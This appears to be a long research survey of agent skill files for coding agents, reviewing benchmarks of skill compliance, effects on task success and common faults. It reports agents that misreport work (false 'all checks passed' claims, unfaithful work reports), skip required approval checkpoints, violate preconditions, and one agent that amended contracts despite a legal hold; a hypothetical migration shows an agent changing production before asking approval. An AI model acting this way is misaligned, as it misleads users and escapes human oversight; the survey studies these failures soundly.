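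| Context | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full file in every prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Pages opened on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The differences are small, and the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Khatri estimates that a design of this size would detect even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

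Khatri's reading of the failures is more informative. Khatri attributes one near miss to the agent's choice of design, not to a missing fact about the repository. The task called for refreshing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. The other near misses were similar, and rerunning two of them with the context file did not turn any failure into a reliable pass.

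One warning did appear to change how Claude worked. The context file for a compiler called opshin said that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without context, 2.44 times with the full file and 1.67 times with the on-demand page. Average time fell from 2,689 seconds to a little over 2,000. Khatri calls this result exploratory because it came from a later analysis, not the efficiency measures chosen in advance. It also comes from a handful of tasks, and Codex showed no similar time saving.

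### How many steps agents follow

Agents can follow an instruction to use a named tool more easily than they can carry out a full procedure. The most detailed measurements of how fully they follow procedures come from Han and colleagues' benchmark, which contains 79 public skills and 177 tasks in nine fields, including databases and software development. They tested eight models in both Claude Code and Codex. Each task has a hidden list of requirements taken from the skill, and automatic checks or a judge model compare the agent's actions and files with that list.

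Compliance is the weighted share of required actions the agent carried out. A separate boundary score gives the weighted share of prohibitions it respected. The overall score is:

skill use = loaded × (0.7 × compliance + 0.3 × boundary)

"Loaded" is 1 if the agent opened the skill and 0 if it didn't. An agent that loaded the migration skill, followed four of five equally weighted steps and broke no prohibition would score 0.86. GPT-5.5 in Claude Code had the highest average score, 0.613.

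Failures to load the skill account for only part of the shortfall. Compliance in runs where the agent did load it shows the rest:

| Model | Compliance in Claude Code | Compliance in Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.638 | 0.626 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.638 | 0.599 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.625 | 0.490 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.590 | 0.304 |

No model scored above 0.638 in either harness, so even the best missed more than a third of the weighted requirements. GPT-5.5's drop in Codex shows that a compliance score depends on the harness as well as the model.

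These scores probably understate how much of an ordinary skill agents follow, because Han and colleagues removed any requirement that a strong model would meet without reading the skill. For example, this filter might remove a requirement to run the tests after a migration but keep one that specifies an unusual order of operations. The benchmark therefore focuses on the steps where the skill matters most, which helps explain why its results look worse than those of Gloaguen and colleagues.

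In 14 of the 16 pairings of model and harness, agents that had loaded a skill scored higher on prohibitions than on required actions. The higher scores are only partly reassuring, because an agent can respect a prohibition by doing nothing. Agents complied most with skills for files, databases and data science, and less with those for business analysis and software architecture. The concrete steps of a database migration are probably easier to follow than a request to consider the long-term design.

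Following only part of a skill may be worse than not having it. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs that used a skill with runs by the same model on the same task without any skills. Task completion was lower with the skill when the skill-use score was below about 0.5, and higher above that. They suggest that an agent can commit to the skill's tools or format and then fail to finish the procedure. That may well happen, but a run that fails for another reason would also tend to score low on both skill use and task completion.

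The scoring is reliable enough to compare groups of models but unreliable for single runs. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 86 of 100 sampled requirements. When the judge rescored the same runs three times, the models' ranking barely changed, but individual compliance scores typically changed by about 0.12.

An average compliance score also treats a missed backup much like any other missed step of the same weight. *SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the instructions in a skill depend on one another, using 86 test cases drawn from public skills. In one case, the agent must delete clinical notes after processing them, but it can produce a plausible success message while the files remain on disk. The graders look for evidence in files and commands, so the message alone is not enough to pass.

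Chen and colleagues tested six models in Claude Code or Codex and report violations in 35.1% to 70.2% of cases. They state that every agent ran on all 86 cases, but no whole number of cases out of 86 rounds to either of those percentages. The other four results are possible with 86 cases and range from 39.5% to 57.0%.

Agents had particular trouble with preconditions, which require something to be true before an action is allowed, such as asking for approval before touching production. They violated 38% to 86% of these, depending on the model. They did much better with fallbacks, such as reading the rollback notes after a failed migration, which they violated in at most 18% of cases.

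These rates don't estimate how often violations happen in everyday work, because Chen and colleagues chose cases with serious consequences, and some of the requests put mild pressure on the agent to get the job done. The grading was also strict. In a check of 16 runs, six contained evidence of both safe and unsafe behaviour, and the graders counted all six as violations. Giving the safe evidence priority would have lowered the violation rate in that sample from 37.5% to 18.8%.

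Three people read 12 of the failed cases, and the audit found none ambiguous, so unclear writing was not the whole explanation. Yet when Chen and colleagues rewrote the skills to make the conditions more prominent, violations fell from 11 of the 12 cases to five. Some of that drop may be luck, since they had picked cases that agents had already failed. But a condition that is clear to a careful human reader may still need to be more prominent for an agent.

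Evidence on skipped and reordered steps is weaker. *AgentLens* (2026) summarises 32 reviews of agents' work, and at least 15 of them describe skipped or merged steps, edits before approval, or a failure to stop at a required checkpoint. One agent jumped from step 2 to step 8. The summary groups these errors together, so it gives no rate for steps done in the wrong order. *SkillCoach* (2026) offers a way to measure step order separately, in which a judge compares the expected order with the actual one and checks that each file existed before a later step used it.

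### When the final report is wrong

At least 10 of the 32 reviews in *AgentLens* found problems with verification, including claims that every check had passed when some had failed or the necessary tools were missing. A user who reads only the final message could not tell that these claims were false.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how common such errors are in real programming sessions by comparing 435 agent reports with records of the preceding work. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. The sample covers coding agents in general, so it doesn't show whether skills make these errors more or less common.

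Yang and colleagues studied 339 other claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected. Of these, 69.3% overstated success, while only 3.8% misstated whether or when an action had happened or what it had changed. Agents therefore seem to invent steps much less often than they overstate the results of real work. The true share of invented steps could be higher, though, because users notice a broken feature more readily than a missing backup.

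One case was a database migration that required the same indexes, which speed up searches, on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two relevant tests passed, and the agent announced, "All tasks complete." But the tests didn't cover tables that already had a key made up of several columns, and for those tables the code exited before creating the indexes.

Agents' reports of failure may be more trustworthy than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which had claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In four of the six unsupported reports on newly built agents, the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. Submitting work isn't good evidence of success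 either. Jarmak cites a model that submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them.

Step 5 of the migration skill offers some protection because it requires the agent to show the migration file and the test results when it asks for approval. The user should still check that the results are the actual output of the test command, and that the tests ran on the version of the file the agent is about to apply.

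## Whether skills raise success on engineering tasks

Three large comparisons of agents with and without skills had different results. In one, curated skills raised the pass rate by 16.6 percentage points. In another, skills from a public marketplace raised the average score by 0.3 points. In the third, web-development skills lowered all four models' scores by 1.3 to 4.2 points. The researchers chose their skills and tasks in very different ways, which explains much of the difference in results.

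### The paired test

An agent that completes a task with a skill might have completed it anyway. To isolate the skill's effect, researchers run the same task twice from identical copies of the project, once with the skill and once without, and keep the model, harness and grading the same. The difference between the results is only an estimate, because an agent can act differently on two runs with the same input.

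Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, applied this test to public software-engineering skills. For each skill, a model wrote ten requirements, which are programming jobs in a real repository that exercise different parts of the skill. A model then turned each requirement into automatic checks. The agent's score is its pass ratio, the share of those checks its code passes. The effect of the skill on one requirement is the requirement delta:

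d = 100 × (pass ratio with the skill − pass ratio without it)

The effect of the skill as a whole is the mean of its ten deltas:

Δ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀) / 10

Suppose the database-migration skill went through this test. On a requirement with ten checks, the agent passes seven without the skill and eight with it, so d = 100 × (0.8 − 0.7) = +10. If six requirements gain 10 points each and the other four don't change, the mean is +6. The mean would also be +6 if one requirement gained 60 points and the other nine didn't change, but a single lucky run could produce that 60-point gain.

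A sign-flip test distinguishes these two cases. If the skill had no effect, each delta would be as likely to be negative as positive. The test therefore computes the mean for all 1,024 combinations of plus and minus signs on the ten deltas. The p-value is the share of these means that are at least as far from zero as the observed mean. With six gains of 10 points, only two of the 64 ways to sign the six non-zero deltas give a mean of +6 or −6, so p is 2/64, or about 0.03. With a single gain of 60, every combination gives +6 or −6, so p is 1.

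A skill with a p-value below 0.05 is labeled Golden if its mean is positive and Harmful if its mean is negative. All other skills are labeled Ineffective, an unfortunate name because a test with ten requirements can easily miss a real effect.

### Almost no average change across 98 public skills

Han, Zhang and colleagues took 98 skills from the marketplace mcpmarket, in areas such as API development, deployment and testing. They had agents attempt each requirement once with the skill and once without it, under each of four combinations of harness and model, which gave 3,920 pairs of runs. A command at the start of the prompt loaded the full skill, so the results don't depend on whether the agent would have opened it on its own.

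| Harness and model | Pass ratio without the skill | Pass ratio with the skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Codex, Kimi-K2.6 | 77.6% | 77.3% |
| Claude Code, Kimi-K2.6 | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| All pairs | 76.6% | 76.9% |

These figures come from the current version of the benchmark. Some later papers still cite an earlier version, in which 39 of the 49 skills produced no improvement.

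In 69% of the pairs, the agent got the same result with and without the skill. In nearly half of those pairs, it passed every check both times, so the skill could not have improved the result. In the other 1,398, it failed the same checks both times.

The pass ratio rose by at least 50 points in 122 pairs and fell by at least 50 in 118, so these large changes nearly cancelled out. Because the agent made only one run under each condition, it is impossible to tell how many of them came from the skills and how many would have appeared between two identical runs.

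Four skills were labeled Golden: `viper-configuration` (+17.7 points), `go-testify-patterns` (+4.9), `junit5-testing` (+3.9) and `fastapi-patterns` (+3.2). Two were labeled Harmful: `asyncio-patterns` (−17.0) and `grafana-dashboards` (−3.0). The test detected no consistent effect for the other 92.

Six labels are not many for 98 tests, because a threshold of 0.05 could produce up to about five by chance even if no skill had any effect (98 × 0.05 = 4.9). The likely number is lower, since the test rarely gives a small p-value when many deltas are zero. When Han, Zhang and colleagues tested each skill separately in each of the four combinations, 392 tests produced only six labels, fewer than the almost 20 that chance could have produced. Two other statistical tests identified the same six skills overall, but this isn't independent confirmation because they used the same data.

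A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0005. With ten deltas, the smallest possible p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002, so no skill could have met the stricter threshold, however large its effect.

The case for `viper-configuration` and `asyncio-patterns` therefore rests on other evidence, which is fairly good. Their effects were much larger than any others (the next largest was +10.1), and each skill's effect had the same direction in all four combinations. The other four labels have much weaker support. Several unlabelled skills had larger average effects, and `fastapi-patterns` raised the score in only two of the four combinations.

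### Viper, asyncio and the misplaced workflow files

One requirement was a settings loader in Hugo, a tool for building websites. The loader had to use an explicit override first, then an environment variable, then a file. Without the skill, the agent wrote its own parser for the settings file and passed 26.7% of the checks. With the skill, it used Viper, a Go library for reading settings that already handles this order of priority, and passed 93.3%.

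Across the ten requirements and four combinations, agents used Viper in all 40 runs with the skill and in 20 of the 40 without it. The loaders that agents wrote themselves often passed the agents' own tests but failed the benchmark's checks. Han, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the skill supplied a procedure the agents often left out. That seems right, although they also say that the requirements expected Viper and that automatic checks can favour particular implementations. Some of the gain may come from choosing the library the checks were designed for.

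The `asyncio-patterns` skill, which covers Python's library for handling many waiting operations at once, lowered the average pass ratio from 83.2% to 66.2%. The ratio fell on eight of the skill's ten requirements, and it fell by 16 to 19 points in every combination. Han, Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to broad guidance that fitted the tasks poorly. This explanation is less certain than the drop itself because they give no step-by-step account of a failed run.

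The clearest account of harm involves `github-actions-templates`, a skill that earned no label overall. GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, called workflows, when code changes. The task was to add four reusable workflows under the `ci/` folder. Without the skill, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 put the files there and passed all 16 checks.

The skill contained a template for almost this exact kind of workflow. The template's first line gave the file's location as `.github/workflows/`, the folder from which GitHub runs a repository's workflows. With the skill loaded, the agent put the four files in `.github/workflows/ci/` and adjusted a reference inside them to match. The checks looked for the files in the folder named in the task, so 14 of the 16 failed. The same mistake on two other requirements accounts for the skill's entire loss of 22.8 points with Haiku. In the other three combinations, the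 average effect was between −0.6 and +2.2 points.

The template was relevant and correct for most repositories, which is probably why the agent copied its details too. *SWE-Skills-Bench* recommends compact guidance over templates with fixed paths and values. It might have been enough to replace the template's path with a note to use the location given in the task.

Misplaced files may be a wider problem. In 39 of the 118 pairs where the run with the skill did at least 50 points worse, the checks found that its output was missing or in the wrong place. They found no such failures in the runs without the skill. This contrast overstates the difference, because the run without the skill did much better in all of these pairs. A fair comparison would also count these failures in the 122 pairs where the skill brought a large gain.

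*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), which compares agents' successful and failed runs, supports the same general explanation. In those runs, skills work best when they anchor agents to a procedure, and they can fail when agents follow them too rigidly or use them in the wrong context.

### Skill length and content in web development

A skill adds text to the context window, and the extra text might hurt whatever its content. To separate the two effects, Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, added a control to the usual paired test. They ran each web project with no skill, with a suitable skill, and with an irrelevant skill within 5% of the same length. The effect of the suitable skill then splits into two parts:

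total effect = length effect + content effect

The length effect is the score with the irrelevant skill minus the score with no skill. The content effect is the score with the suitable skill minus the score with the irrelevant one.

Their benchmark, WebDev-Skills-Bench, uses 31 public skills and 50 projects, each with 20 tasks that build on one another. The agent gets two attempts at each task, and the project ends if both fail. Yang and Fan judged which skills suited which projects and tested the 117 suitable pairs three times with each model. These were the average changes in the share of tasks solved within two attempts, in percentage points:

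| Model | Total effect | Length effect | Content effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |

For Sonnet and Qwen, an irrelevant skill caused most or all of the loss. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, length made little difference, and Yang and Fan conclude that the skills' content misled these models. The evidence for this second conclusion is weaker, because Yang and Fan do not claim that the content effects are statistically distinguishable from zero, as the length effects for Sonnet and Qwen are. They also warn that Sonnet's overall score varied by about four points between repeated runs, as much as its total loss.

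Skills still helped in a share of the suitable pairs that ranged from 17% for Qwen to 36% for DeepSeek. They also raised token use by 72% to 91% for three models and by 394% for DeepSeek, whose baseline was low because many of its projects ended early when it had no skill.

The most reliable losses were on easy tasks, where they ranged from 4.0 points for GPT-5.1 to 10.7 for Qwen. Yang and Fan think skills can make an agent less flexible on its second attempt. In one example, Sonnet was working on a blog application that needed a form titled "Create Blog". On the first attempt, with or without the skill, Sonnet also put "Create Blog" on the submit button, and the test failed because its search for that phrase found two matches.

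On the second attempt without the skill, Sonnet changed the button to "Submit", and the project continued to task 11. The skill recommended that button labels restate the operation, and with it loaded, Sonnet changed the button to "Create Blog Post". That label still contained the phrase, and the project ended at task 4, though a user might well prefer it to "Submit". This is one run out of three, so it illustrates the explanation but doesn't show how often it applies.

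Yang and Fan then studied which parts of a skill help. They chose five skill-project pairs with consistent gains and removed either the positive rules, the warnings about what not to do, or the code examples. The full skills raised scores by 5.1 points. On average, warnings contributed 3.1 of those points, positive rules contributed nothing, and code examples lowered scores by 0.7 points.

The average effect of examples obscures differences between models. Examples added 8.3 points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for Qwen but subtracted 15.3 for Sonnet. Removing them also saved about 34,000 input tokens per run. Yang and Fan therefore recommend keeping short warnings and being cautious with long examples.

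That advice is sensible on cost, but the evidence on success is limited. With five pairs, the plausible range for the effect of warnings is −3.3 to +9.8 points. Another test, which treats each task as a separate observation, gives p = 0.008. But when a project ends early, all of its remaining tasks count as failures, so one mistake can produce many of the failures that this test counts separately.

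Yang and Fan's design also differs from ordinary skill use because the text of SKILL.md was in the prompt from the first task onward, whether or not the agent needed it. This made it more like a context file. An agent that loaded the skill only after running into trouble might avoid some of the losses on easy tasks.

### Why SkillsBench found a large gain

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from eight fields. Each task came with curated skills, and an attempt passed only if it met every check. The task instructions never named the skills, so the agents had to discover them themselves. Over three attempts per task and condition, the average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. Every combination improved with skills, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

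The published figures have changed as the benchmark has grown. Yang and Fan cite an average gain of 16.2 points from an early version, and Liu and colleagues ran their search experiments on 84 tasks rather than 87.

Li and colleagues also report the normalised gain, which adjusts for how much room each agent had to improve:

normalised gain = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (100% − pass rate without)

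Skills raised GPT-5.5 in Codex from 46.8% to 66.5%, which closed 37% of the gap to a perfect score. The average across all combinations was 25.5%, compared with about 1.5% in SWE-Skills-Bench. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks score partial success differently, but it shows that the higher starting point in SWE-Skills-Bench can't explain most of the disagreement.

The choice of tasks probably explains more. Li and colleagues received 400 proposed tasks and kept 87. Contributors had to show that a task was significantly easier with its skills, and reviewers rejected tasks where the skills made no measurable difference. In SWE-Skills-Bench, the result was the same with and without the skill in 69% of pairs. If Han, Zhang and colleagues had rejected requirements where the skill made no difference, their average might have moved further from zero in either direction. The 16.6-point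 gain therefore shows how much good skills can help where the agent needs them, not how much a typical skill helps with typical work.

The skills were also better than average. Li and colleagues rated skills on a 12-point scale and chose theirs from the top quarter. Their selection averaged 10.1, compared with 6.2 for public skills overall.

| | SkillsBench | SWE-Skills-Bench | WebDev-Skills-Bench |
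| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skills | High-rated, matched to each task | Public, from a marketplace | Public, from prominent repositories |
| Tasks | Proposed by contributors and screened for a difference with skills | Written by a model from each skill | Taken from an existing benchmark |
| How skills reached the agent | The agent found and opened them | A command loaded them | They were in the prompt from the start |
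| Average change | +16.6 points | +0.3 points | −1.3 to −4.2 points |

The effect of skills also varied by field. Skills raised pass rates by 28.8 points in natural science but by 11.6 points on the 16 software-engineering tasks, from 37.6% to 49.2%. Li and colleagues suggest that models gain less from skills in software engineering because they were trained on more of it. Two of the largest gains came on tasks that agents almost never solved without skills. On one of these, which involved replaying a language model's cache, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4%.

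The level of detail in the task descriptions may also matter. The requirements in SWE-Skills-Bench name the files to change, list edge cases and define when the task is finished. A programmer's request is usually much less detailed, and a skill might help more when it has to supply the missing details. None of the three studies tested this.

Even in SkillsBench, 13 of the 87 tasks had lower pass rates with skills, by up to 7.4 points. In some failed runs, the skill led the agent into an unnecessarily heavy procedure or away from a better approach it would have used without the skill. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, compared with 10 for those with four or more. Tasks with very long, comprehensive skills gained only 0.7 points. These comparisons fit the losses that Yang and Fan found from length alone, but they involve different tasks, so they don't prove that shortening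 a given skill would improve it.

*Grounded Skill Synthesis from Code at Scale for Agentic Intelligence* (2026) found that skills raised scores even though nobody had matched them to the test tasks by hand. The skills came from a large bank derived from existing code. Each model produced an answer, then reviewed it using relevant skills from the bank. The control used the same review step without skills. Scores were higher with skills in 57 of 72 comparisons across eight benchmarks, including all nine on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software issues. Each model's average score rose by 2.3 to 7.4 points.

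A skill may do less damage in a review because the agent has already chosen an approach before it reads the template. This is a guess, since the experiment did not compare using skills in a review with loading the same skills at the start.

### When the model or harness changes

The same skill can help one agent much more than another. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, `vitest-unit-testing` raised the score of Codex with GPT-5.4-mini by 41.3 points. Vitest is a tool for testing JavaScript code, and it was not preinstalled in the projects. Without the skill, Codex installed the necessary tools for only four of the ten requirements and submitted code for the other six without running the project's tests. With the skill, it installed the tools and ran the tests every time. The other three combinations of agent and model installed the tools in nine or ten cases even without the skill, so it had little to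 add. Their average changes ranged from −9.5 to +8.0 points.

Kimi-K2.6 ran in both Codex and Claude Code, and 40 of the 98 skills raised its score in one harness and lowered it in the other. The largest reversal was for `statsmodels-regression`, a statistical modelling skill, which lowered the score by 18.6 points in Codex and raised it by 26.5 in Claude Code.

Chance could produce a count similar to 40, so the count is not strong evidence that harnesses matter. If every effect were random noise, about half of the skills would change sign, or somewhat fewer because some effects were exactly zero. Six skills had positive effects in all four combinations and five had negative effects in all four, close to the roughly six of each that random signs would give. The correlations between combinations are low, from −0.11 to 0.21, but with one run per condition, they can't distinguish skills that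 work differently in each harness from skills that do very little in any of them.

Li and colleagues offer better evidence on harnesses because they repeated each task three times. They tested three models both in the model developer's own harness and in OpenHands, an open-source alternative. The gains from skills were:

| Model | Developer's own harness | OpenHands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points (Codex) | +15.8 points |
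| Claude Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points (Claude Code) | +11.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points (Gemini CLI) | +19.0 points |

All three models gained more from skills in their developer's harness, though the differences are only four to seven points and may be partly due to chance. Opus 4.7's pass rate without skills was almost the same in both harnesses, at 43.0% and 42.1%, so a better starting pass rate doesn't explain its larger gain in Claude Code.

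Stronger models did not consistently benefit more or less from skills than weaker ones. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 had a high pass rate without skills and gained 8.4 points with them, while GLM 5.1 started lower and gained 25.7. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite started lowest of all and gained only 4.1. A weak model may be unable to carry out a skill's advice even when it needs it.

In WebDev-Skills-Bench, a skill's effect on one model also barely predicted its effect on another. A database skill raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 33% to 67% on one project but lowered DeepSeek from 42% to 20%. Yang and Fan picked this extreme pair from many, so the size of the contrast isn't typical. Teams still have good reason to test a skill on the model that will use it, especially if they check their skills on an expensive model and then switch to a cheaper one.

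### Security skills in the Linux kernel

In *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (October 2026), Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues tested skills on a much harder task, finding vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They chose 37 public security skills and 100 real vulnerabilities published in June 2026. They ran Claude Code with each skill on each vulnerability, using four models, for 14,800 runs in total. The prompt named the files to inspect. A fully correct answer had to identify the type of vulnerability, the function that contained it and the statement responsible.

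Across all runs, 11.1% met all three conditions and 71.2% met none. DeepSeek-V4-Pro met all three most often, in 20.2% of its runs, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 at 12.8%, DeepSeek-V3.2 at 5.8% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 5.5%.

Xue and colleagues did not run the agents without a skill, so these low scores are not evidence that the skills failed. An agent with no skill might have found 5% of the vulnerabilities or 15%. The study does show that the skills differ. The best skill led to fully correct answers in 15.75% of its 400 runs and the worst in 3%. Over that many runs, luck would rarely move a score near 11% by more than about three percentage points, so at least some of the difference must come from the skills.

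The better skills usually combined a broad search for suspicious code with a separate step to verify each suspicion. Several of the weaker ones began with a narrow list of patterns. This difference could plausibly explain the scores, but Xue and colleagues identified it by reading the skills after seeing how they scored.

The type of vulnerability mattered even more. Agents correctly identified 39.5% of out-of-bounds writes, where a program writes past the end of a block of memory. The evidence for such a bug is often close together in the code. The rate was below 5% for six other types, including locking errors, which can depend on the timing of code in different places.

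Skills that had scored well also did poorly on new cases. Xue and colleagues later ran five of the strongest skills on another 100 kernel vulnerabilities with the same models. Before any changes to the skills, only 6.05% of the answers were fully correct. That is lower than the average for all 37 skills on the original set, so the new vulnerabilities were probably harder. The top-ranked skill fell from 15.75% to 5.25% and finished last of the five.

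### Results on newer models

Newer models have replaced most of those in these benchmarks. Yang and Fan tested a May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic released Sonnet 5 in June 2026. Han, Zhang and colleagues used smaller or cheaper models, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5. Li and colleagues included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are no longer their developers' strongest models. The kernel study used Sonnet 5 and an August 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it had no baseline, so its results cannot show whether skills helped them.

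Vals AI, which publishes model evaluations, has run SkillsBench on some newer models, each with and without skills. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads the Vals AI ranking at $0.09 per task, and Muse Spark 1.1 scored 59.19% at $0.45. A model can rank high without gaining the most from skills. In Li and colleagues' results, GPT-5.5 in OpenHands had the highest pass rate with skills, but 11 of the other 17 combinations of model and harness gained more from them.

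As models improve, skills that teach common good practice will probably become less useful. The Vitest skill helped one agent install its tools, but the other three combinations hardly needed the reminder. A skill that records a team's private procedures may stay useful longer, because a model can't learn them from public training data. All three benchmarks used skills about general subjects, so they provide little evidence about a migration skill that describes one company's staging database and approval process.

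A team can run its own paired test. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) describes ACES, a system that runs tasks chosen by a skill's author, with and without the skill, as part of a software project's automatic checks. Repeating the test after changing models would show whether the skill still helps enough to justify the space it takes up in the context window.

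## Faults in skills written in good faith

Automatic checks flag faults in most public skills. Many of these faults are trivial, but some of the most dangerous look like ordinary, correct instructions. Even if the author has tested every line, a skill can still fail on another machine, alongside another skill, or after the project changes.

### What 138,133 skill files contained

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, collected SKILL.md files from GitHub's code search, cloned repositories and the agentskills.in registry. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so they split their search into more than 40 narrower ones. After removing exact copies, they had 138,133 files from 20,556 repositories. They kept unpopular and abandoned projects. One repository supplied 17,284 files.

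They then ran 31 automatic checks on every file. Fourteen come from the format's specification and Claude Code's documentation. The other 17 cover wider problems, such as passwords left in the text or commands that work on only one operating system. Overall, 91.8% of the files failed at least one check, and the average file had 2.5 faults.

| Fault | Share of files |
| --- | --- |
| Description doesn't say when to use the skill | 52.3% |
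| Skill's name repeated as the top heading | 44.3% |
| Too much code or too many examples in SKILL.md, or a long file with no supporting folders | 37.0% |
| Installation notes, change logs, licence text or unfinished markers | 16.8% |
| Description too long | 14.3% |
| Instructions too long | 10.4% |
| New role for the agent, overridden instructions or mismatched scope | 6.8% |
| Passwords, personal file paths or commands that skip safety checks | 5.8% |
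| Fixed model names, platform paths or commands for one operating system | 5.8% |
| Destructive commands without confirmation, or hidden errors | 4.7% |

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.3% of the files violate the official specification, but that figure overstates the problem. They count repeating the skill's name as a heading as a fault, although the specification allows any formatting in the instructions. The sample migration skill repeats its name this way. Its revised description would probably fail too, because the study's recommended limit is 250 characters, while the specification allows 1,024. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the heading fault cosmetic and warn against concluding that 92% of skills are broken.

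To validate the 31 checks, Zhang and colleagues wrote one file that should fail each check and one that should pass it, and every check gave the right answers. When they loosened and tightened the numerical limits on a sample of 10,000 skills, the share with at least one fault stayed between 88.8% and 94.6%. But they did not read a sample of the flagged public files to count false alarms. For example, a check may flag a skill for detecting prompt injection because it contains a phrase typical of prompt injection. They call this missing audit the most important gap in their validation and treat the rates for safety and role faults as upper limits.

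They conclude that weak descriptions are the clearest obstacle to reuse. They searched the descriptions of 20,000 skills by keyword, using queries built from repository metadata. The right skill came first in 88.5% of searches if its description had passed the checks and in 82.6% if it had not. With queries built only from names and file paths, the figures were 26.7% and 24.3%. They present these gaps as a minimum, but also say that the gaps might shrink if a model chose skills by meaning, and most harnesses do let a model choose. In the GitHub issues that Zhang and colleagues sorted, users also complained about descriptions (69 issues) about as often as about instructions (75).

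The researchers think the faults arise because many skill writers solve a problem in conversation with an agent and then save the conversation as a skill. That would explain the leftover file paths, installation notes and model names, but the researchers haven't tested it. They also read 419 skills that had passed every check, all from popular repositories. These skills consistently recorded local knowledge about a project or service and contained little general programming advice.

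### How different faults cause trouble

The 31 checks group faults mostly by where they appear in the file. For someone using a skill, it is more useful to know what the agent will do when it reaches one. The migration skill could go wrong in at least six ways:

| Fault | Example | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works only on the author's machine | `backup.sh` saves to `/Users/maria/backups` | The script fails, and the agent picks another folder or skips the backup |
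| Missing dependency | A colleague copied SKILL.md without `rollback.md` | After a failed migration, the agent improvises |
| Outdated interface | The migration tool has changed what one of its options does | The command fails, or succeeds and does something else |
| Vague scope | "Use when the user mentions a migration" | The skill loads for a move between hosting services |
| No stopping condition | "Correct the migration and run the tests again" | The agent keeps editing, or weakens a test it cannot fix |
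| Contradiction | The context file forbids edits to generated migration files, and step 3 requires them | The agent follows one instruction and breaks the other |

The first two faults usually produce an error message, but the agent receives it and may work around the problem without telling the user. The other four may produce no error message.

Reasonable figures exist for only some of these faults. None of the 31 checks tests whether a file or program named in a skill exists, so the study has no rate for missing dependencies. *SkillOps* (2026) includes missing files and outdated references among six kinds of damage, but its experiments add the damage to skills deliberately, so they can't show how common it is.

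The closest evidence on stopping conditions comes from *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which examined 84,200 skills from GitHub. Only 49.6% contained instructions for handling a failure, and 35.2% contained a step for verifying the result. A model labelled the text, and its labels matched human labels for 88% of passages. Some short skills may need neither instruction, but a skill that changes a database needs both. Huang and colleagues also found that 28.9% of skills gave no condition for use, well below the 52.3% in the larger study. The two studies defined the fault differently, and Huang and colleagues kept only skills with more than three recorded changes, which probably removed many careless ones.

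Contradictions are harder to count because each text may be sensible by itself. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated office tasks, provides an example. A general safety rule required agents to ignore instructions embedded in documents. One document, a legal review, prohibited amending any contracts until the client had been notified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the legal restriction but classified it as an embedded instruction and changed all five contracts.

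### A staging server that becomes production

Suppose the author of the migration skill makes step 4 more specific by adding the server's address:

```markdown
4. Apply the migration to staging (`db-2.internal`) and check that the application still starts.
```

This is correct in March. In June, the team moves its customers to `db-2` and sets up `db-3` as the new staging server. It updates `config/staging.env`, the settings file that the application and `backup.sh` both read, but nobody remembers that the address is also in a skill.

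In July, a user asks the agent to rename the `phone` column to `mobile`. The agent runs `backup.sh`, which reads the settings file, backs up `db-3` and reports success. The agent generates the migration, and the tests pass on a separate test database. Following step 4, it then applies the migration to `db-2`. The live application still queries a column called `phone`, so customers start to see errors.

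The agent's next check passes because it starts the new version of the application, which uses the new column name and works with `db-2`. The agent then shows the user the test results and asks for approval to change production, although it has already changed production and backed up the wrong database.

Nothing in this sequence triggers a warning, because the skill's header is valid, the server exists, and the migration tool finishes without an error. The approval rule in step 5 depends on the agent recognising production, but step 4 labels that server as staging. A separate password for production would have stopped the agent at the login, but the accounts moved with the server. A model might notice signs of live traffic and stop, but the skill doesn't include an instruction to check for them.

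One different line would have prevented the damage:

```markdown
4. Apply the migration to the database named in `config/staging.env` and check that the application still starts.
```

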